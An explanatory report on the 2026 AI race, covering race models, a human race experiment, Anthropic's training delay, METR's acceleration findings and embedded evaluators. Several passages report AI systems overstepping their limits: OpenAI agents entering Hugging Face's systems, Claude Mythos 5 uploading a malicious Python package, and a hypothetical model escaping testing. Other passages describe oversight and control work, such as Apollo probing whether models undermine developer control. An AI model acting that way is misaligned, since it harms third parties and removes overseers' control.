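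The administration could also obstruct a slowdown through antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. The rule protects customers. If four companies that control most of the market agreed to hold back better models, businesses would have to keep paying for the old ones, and the companies could save money on research. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published on the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, told the companies in its summary to stop pretending that they needed the law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

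Some parts of the plan carry more legal risk than others. A company that admits evaluators or delays its own model has not made an agreement with a competitor. A joint limit on how fast models may improve carries the most legal risk, even if the motive is safety. Amodei conceded this when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's help.

Leicht noted that some people thought the president could use antitrust powers to stop the industry from coordinating, and Trump had just called the industry's reasons for doing so a conspiracy. A cautious company lawyer could advise against signing without believing that an antitrust case would succeed. But antitrust could also be a convenient excuse, since it does not prevent any company from publishing the terms on which it would slow down and asking Congress to impose them on everyone.

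A law that set the pace would remove most of the difficulty, because the companies would then be following the government's rules rather than an agreement among themselves. Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to pass one in time.

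## What models and experiments show about racing, 2016 to 2026

The argument over Amodei's essay depended on guesses about how a developer reacts when a rival slows down, speeds up or hides its progress. Researchers have turned such guesses into mathematical models, and two of the researchers paid volunteers to play a simple version of the race. The models show what someone has to assume to conclude that competition is dangerous, but they cannot predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do.

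### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model behind much of the later work. It began as a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI and Society* published it in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Only the first AI affects the outcome. It works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

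A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when µ is small.

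Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ on average. It also loses ε/*n* on average, because the races it would have won anyway are now more likely to end in disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*).

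Each extra team lowers this figure. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to matter, but a little extra speed is worth as much to it as before.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, and its level of safety, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and the enmity between teams, *e*. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, for an average payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The leader cuts its safety only until overtaking stops being worthwhile, at *s* = Δ/*e*, so it takes more risk when the runner-up is closer. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

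The table gives the formulas for low values of µ (at higher values, some or all teams choose complete safety). The percentages are the chances of disaster when µ and *e* are both 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | 67% | 83% |
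| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | 67% | 83% |

Knowing how capable they and their rivals are makes the race more dangerous, because teams can then take risks when risks could help them win. Without that knowledge, a team gives up safety with no way to tell whether this will change the result. A team that knows it is weak has good reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has good reason to hurry.

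Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

In the model, less enmity always lowers the risk of disaster. Halving *e* in the table's example would cut that risk from 50% to zero for two uninformed teams, and from 80% to 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that "friendly teams make friendly AIs" and recommended joint projects, mergers and efforts to build trust. On this view, personal feuds between the heads of the AI companies are themselves a safety problem, because a chief executive who cannot bear to see a particular rival win will accept more risk to prevent it.

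### Volunteers in a race

In the model, every team works out its best choice and expects the others to do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people actually do in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The researchers collected the data in 2024 and 2025 and published the results in July 2026.

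Each volunteer ran an imaginary company racing against one other company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also immediately earned more points, with 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever went furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

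At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, and a company advances 1 step in each safe round and 1.5 in each unsafe one. A company that is always safe advances 9 steps. One that is unsafe in three rounds advances 10.5, so a rival needs four unsafe rounds, for 11 steps, to pass it. Five would beat four, and so on, until both companies are unsafe in every round. Each would then advance 13.5 steps, and neither would be closer to winning than when both were safe.

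The scoring shows why people might start to play unsafely. With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who are always safe get 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe average about 27. But a player facing a safe opponent can take the whole prize by playing a single unsafe round, which yields about 103 points on average. With a maximum risk of 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, since two players who are always unsafe average 61 points, slightly more than two safe ones.

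Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices, and it did not.

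They added the 10% group later, after people did not behave as the original model predicted. Players in this group acted unsafely 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect that only just reached statistical significance. People responded somewhat to the size of the risk, but not to the difference between 60% and 90%.

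The results about competition come from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. In the most detailed analysis, a player with a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option after a round in which both players were safe would have had about a 65% chance if the opponent had been unsafe instead. Players who had fallen behind also chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. After a round in which both had been safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance to about 57%.

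The paper is named after the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is fairly weak. It was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. After a round in which a player had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. In another analysis, which allowed for differences between groups of players, the effects of lagging and of the opponent's last move both fell just short of significance.

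The rules could explain this behavior even if fear played no part. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher payments for unsafe rounds without risk. In a real race, an accident could ruin a company that is behind as easily as it could ruin the leader.

The researchers acknowledge a more basic gap in the experiment's evidence about competition. Every player had a rival, and without a group that developed the technology alone, nobody can tell whether rivalry made people less careful or they simply liked the option that paid more. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster would hurt many people who had no part in the decision.

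In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's two models did so 22% and 33% of the time. The researchers also examined an eighth, smaller model more closely. It could recite the rules almost perfectly but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, and in some tests its choices depended on which letter stood for "safe". The percentages are therefore poor evidence of how cautious the models are outside the game, and no evidence about the companies that made them.

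### When two firms can hold back

Players in the experiment seemed to respond to unsafe choices by making unsafe choices themselves. If companies do the same, the prospect of retaliation might keep them all careful. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when this would happen in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paper dated twelve days after Amodei's essay.

Their model has two firms, each of which can increase its capability at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk per unit of time may grow with the distance above the threshold.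 A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases, and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's increases.

A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety gains extra capability at a rate of 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the benefit. If a leader slows while its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up more, (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, changing risk does.

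- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible, since each firm does better by racing whatever the other does.
- Between the two amounts, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint can last and permanent racing cannot, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved faster, at *g* = 0.9, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, but some racing may remain possible however fast it moves.

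The middle range works like a stag hunt. The firms don't need a law or a court to enforce an agreement not to speed up, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. Public statements like those made in September could help in this range, but they have no effect below the lower boundary.

Restraint can also fail if a firm cares mostly about the near future, because it then has less to lose from a later disaster. The leader may also keep racing if capabilities are already far above the threshold by the time it considers pausing, because safety would take a long time to catch up and its existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime.

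In this model, a hazard is also "low" only from the firms' point of view. They count only the profits they would lose, so both firms could still race despite a risk that the public would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account.

Secrecy weakens restraint because it delays retaliation. Developers have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. If a rival learns of a new model only when it is released, after a lag of *L*, a firm can race in secret and gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With a six-month lag and *g* = 0.5, the lead is worth three months of full-speed progress. The rival will race once it finds out, but the firm that raced first keeps its lead. At intermediate hazard levels, restraint therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. Restraint is impossible at low hazard, however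 open the firms are, and can survive any lag when the hazard is high enough.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking progress inside the companies. This partly answers Karpf's objection that METR has no power to punish anyone, because in the model the rival does the punishing. But the rival has to learn what the evaluator found, and companies may refuse to let evaluators pass on commercial secrets.

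Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, teams choose once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting their speed, so they can also use that knowledge to detect cheating. Real developers can use information in both ways. An evaluator's report that a company is keeping to an agreed pace might reassure its rivals, while a report that those rivals are only a few weeks behind could make them hurry.

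Two of the model's assumptions make restraint look easier than it probably is. The first is that everyone knows where the safety threshold is, whereas OpenAI misjudged the security of its own test in July. The second is that safety advances by itself at a fixed speed, so firms never have to choose between spending on safety and on capability.

### Impatience, shared danger and the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models that choice as a decision about computing power. Three laboratories each decide what share of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three hope to earn. Finishing early improves a laboratory's odds of winning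 a large commercial prize but does not guarantee it. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a laboratory accepted it. The answer is a cut of 8.3% in the cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up over the whole period. Three motives make up this figure:

- **Impatience** accounts for 0.25 points, because money that arrives later is worth less.
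- **Harm borne by others** accounts for 0.50 points, because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds.
- **The contest for the prize** accounts for the remaining 7.5 points.

If a single rule bound all three laboratories, impatience would be the only remaining reason to hurry. They would all finish together, so none would lose the prize by delaying, and whoever wrote the rule would take the whole danger into account. The rule's writer would therefore accept a month's delay in return for cutting the danger by just 0.25%.

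| Who sets the pace | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three competing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

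In Gan's model, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the 75% risk under open competition and the 6% risk under a common rule. If each laboratory is first made to count all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the motives reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds will take three times as much risk for the same chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

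These percentages look more precise than they are. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that competing laboratories use half their computing for capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5 points are therefore the remainder after subtracting the other two motives, and Gan did not measure them in any market.

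If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the harm borne by others becomes the larger share. If the chance is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would make the laboratories spend half their computing on capability research. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10%, though these do not assume a race at full speed.

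In Gan's model of three laboratories, if one slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down too, from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three. This is some evidence against the view that restraint by one company is pointless, but it does not address Anthropic's worry about careless rivals, because the laboratories in the model are all equally careful.

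More laboratories make the outcome worse, as they usually do in Armstrong's model. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, competition would push the share for capability research up to 75%, leaving less for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. It would fall to about 4% if a common rule also set the pace.

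In Gan's model, complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger that its research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model covers only the danger of losing control of AI, but publication could also help people who want to misuse it.

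### Safety as a selling point

In all of these models, caution slows a company down and never wins it customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that this is often wrong for ordinary accidents, because customers will pay more for a product that does not harm or embarrass them. Where rival products are similar, companies may even compete on safety and end up spending more on it than the accidents would justify.

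Competition gives every developer a reason to try to eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Hallucinations keep banks and other cautious businesses from using AI for important work, so a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Alphabet's loss of market value after Bard's error and the push for reliability in OpenAI's "code red" both fit this pattern.

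This kind of discipline works only if customers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves. Anyone can look up how often a model hallucinates, but few people can tell beforehand whether months of conversation with a chatbot might reinforce a delusion, and most do not know what happens to their data.

Trout thinks competition has the opposite effect when the risk is a rare catastrophe. The victims may not be customers, and a company can't easily show its customers that it prevented a disaster. In 2025 Trout gave the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. A year later, OpenAI's agents did something similar when they entered the systems of Hugging Face, which had not been using the models as a customer.

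Trout gives several more reasons to expect companies to spend too little on preventing such dangers. Safety research costs about the same however many customers a company has, so it pays less when more companies divide the market. Rivals can also copy the results. A terrible accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, which tempts each company to rely on the others to be careful. A young company that is losing money has more to fear from falling behind and losing its investors than from a disaster that will probably never happen.

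The evidence from other industries is mixed. One study that Trout cites found that companies spent more on pollution control in industries with fewer competitors, but later work contradicted it. Other research has found that companies with thin profit margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries. Trout recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes and works for a company that insures AI risks, so that recommendation deserves more scepticism than the distinction between the two kinds of accident.

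That distinction fits GPT-4o, since few customers would have noticed or asked about the tests that OpenAI rushed. But ordinary and catastrophic safety overlap. Developers use some of the same training methods to make a chatbot more helpful and to make it follow their rules, so competition leads them to fund some research that might also prevent a disaster. Many experts doubt that refining these methods will be enough to keep much more capable systems safe.

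### From imaginary laboratories to real ones

None of this research observed a frontier developer making a decision, so it cannot show how much sooner OpenAI released a model because of a rival's launch, or whether Google would have tested Gemini for longer without competitors. It also cannot show which of Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges the industry is in, because that depends on the risk of disaster, which nobody has measured.

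The models also treat each company as a single person with fixed aims, but in November 2023 OpenAI's directors, employees and investors wanted different things. The models assume that everyone knows how dangerous it is to hurry, and the volunteers could see their current risk on the screen in every round. Real managers disagree about the danger. One who rushes may believe that the risk is small, or may accept a large risk for a larger prize. Both would behave alike in a race but respond to different remedies. Better evidence of danger might change the mind of the manager who thinks the risk is small, while the other would need a smaller prize or a rule that also bound the rivals.

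Developers have some of the missing numbers. They know what share of their computing goes to capability research, the central quantity in Gan's model, and how long they keep a new AI model internal before releasing it, the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Embedded evaluators could record both before and after a competitor's launch, if their agreements with the companies let them see the data and publish what they find.

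## October to December 2026: what the companies did after calling for a slower pace

Outside evaluators started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, and one group estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would not begin training its next frontier model before January. OpenAI had paused some of its training in September after a security failure. There is no public sign of a similar delay at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

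### Anthropic puts off its next model

Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic had planned to start pre-training a new generation of Claude in November, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced a delay of at least six weeks. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve its models' alignment. It moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that make its models more capable.

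Customers could keep using Anthropic's current models, though IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reported that the company also postponed some product launches. Smaller research projects continued, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports.

Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had caused the delay, but he did not claim that Anthropic had never had an incident. Gangwar (2026) recalled in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code.

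In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone, but nine months later it acted alone in delaying the training of its latest model. The delay is more convincing than an essay because it gives rivals six weeks to gain ground. It still required fairly little sacrifice, because customers could not yet buy the postponed model and Anthropic could use the spare chips to serve them or run smaller experiments. Amodei's essay is the only original source for the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and the other news stories repeat his announcement.

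Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The more often Anthropic trains such a model, the more the rule slows it down. If it finished one every 90 days and each immediately sped up work on the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 14 days, or 16%. If it finished one every 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by up to 47%. The rule would therefore restrain very rapid self-improvement much more than progress at today's speed. The real effect is probably smaller in both cases, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

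### What the other companies did

OpenAI's September pause affected its most powerful models. Like the company's July pause, it was a response to a failure, whereas Anthropic says it acted before anything went wrong. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weaker evidence that it would slow down without a visible failure.

Google DeepMind gave two different accounts of how much AI was contributing to its progress. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), it reported that AI was writing most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. It said about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. On 29 November, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts may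 have used different definitions, or the situation may have changed in the weeks between them. Neither mentions slowing down, which Hassabis had cautiously supported in September.

Musk, who had written "Dario is right", said on 10 November that xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). Musk is often optimistic about his products, but nothing in this prediction suggests that he meant to hold Grok back.

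OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. In March the best models had scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% under the standard conditions and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. These releases do not in themselves break the September promises. Amodei had warned then that progress would "still seem fast" even at a slower pace, and nobody had said how much slower it should be.

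### Twice as fast

On 5 November, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate came from METR, the nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's o3. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees worked inside Anthropic. They studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

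METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

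When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later improvement look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

The researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without AI's help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and the models may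 have improved less at vaguer work.

Most of the year that METR examined came before Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, so the estimate does not show that Anthropic sped up after calling for a slowdown. Amodei had given this acceleration as a reason for slowing down. The later delay was small by comparison. Even if the company made no progress for six weeks, working at double speed for the other 46 weeks would give it about 1.8 times its old yearly progress.

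A more serious problem for Anthropic is that its public Risk Report in August left out how close the company thought AI was to doubling the speed of its research. Anthropic wrote there that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was perhaps defensible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

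METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Under Anthropic's safety policy, even a confirmed doubling in the speed of AI progress would not automatically delay a model, because the company's promises to delay also depend on its rivals.

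Anthropic did not comment immediately. On 4 December its head of UK and Ireland answered questions from Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the company "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions. But Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report.

### What the evaluators may publish

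Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company explains that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is one of the clearest cases of competition limiting what the public can learn about safety. The redactions protect Anthropic's lead, but they also have a less selfish justification, since publishing methods for faster AI research could speed up every developer. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material would have helped a rival. White conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off.

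In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not veto METR's reports and would require only narrow redactions. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower publishing rights than METR.

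The November redactions look broad. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so outsiders know to be cautious.

On 12 September Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a more limited arrangement, in which four organisations would each examine a particular question. They would publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI could redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

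| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and possibly how well its monitors work | METR sets priorities within the agreed run |
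| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

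Employees often know where a test is weak, so the restrictions on talking to them matter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

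Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had invited credible outsiders without being forced to, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. That is hard to dispute, since the outsiders could not use Slack or speak freely to staff, as employees normally can. The programme somewhat supports Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", since OpenAI made its promise after Anthropic did. But OpenAI adopted a weaker version, as one would expect if copying a rival's practice is worthwhile only while it requires fairly little sacrifice.

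In November, Amodei described how he tries to encourage such copying. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people have done this. This is plausible, but he is describing the success of his own strategy and gives no figures.

### Dismissals and resignations at OpenAI

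OpenAI's rules on talking to assessors were a sensitive subject because it had just fired three safety researchers in a dispute that involved one assessor, METR. On 9 October it announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports that the researchers dispute the findings and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

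The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a real rule while doing work that served the public, and the company may have enforced the rule more strictly because the work was awkward for it. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was without seeing the messages.

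The case is harder to judge because METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives OpenAI an ordinary commercial reason to control what its staff tell METR. The same control can also keep embarrassing facts from getting out. Whatever OpenAI intended, a researcher who saw three colleagues lose their jobs might hesitate to approach an assessor.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves attention because he knew better than most people how the company turned its test results into public statements, although a judgement about culture is hard to test.

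On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter, went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave all the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio 2026). If enough of them left, a company might find it harder to hire, reassure customers or finish work that depends on their skills, but it could also replace them with people who object less. OpenAI's history offers some support for each view. It lost nearly half its safety researchers in 2024 and kept releasing models, yet those who left supplied much of what the public knows about the company. The outcome at Anthropic might differ, because so many of its staff say they joined for the sake of safety.

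### Credit for a proof

OpenAI and Anthropic also quarrelled over mathematics. On 8 September, four days before Altman endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

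The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their unpublished work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies seeing the work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, but the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations can break down even without an outside force.

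The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI copied its rival's method, only heard that the rival was close to a result, or did neither. OpenAI's records of when its agents began and what instructions they received would help. The dispute changed no known decision about safety, but it shows how little the two companies' researchers trusted each other in the same weeks that their chief executives were asking for coordination. It also shows why an expert might hesitate to type an unpublished idea into a competitor's product.

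### Who should make the decisions?

In late November the argument turned to whether people should ever let superintelligent AI govern them. On 25 November Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over decision-making power to AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

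Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Newsweek, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, from AI that governs society, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

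Some employees' expectations are weak evidence of a company's policy. Altman and Wang also had an obvious interest in appearing more protective of human control than a competitor that had just sold shares to the public. Amodei's distinction makes sense for a car but is less clear for a system that runs a hospital or, as at Anthropic, does much of a company's research. People could lose control of such work gradually, through many separate tasks, without anyone deciding to give it up.

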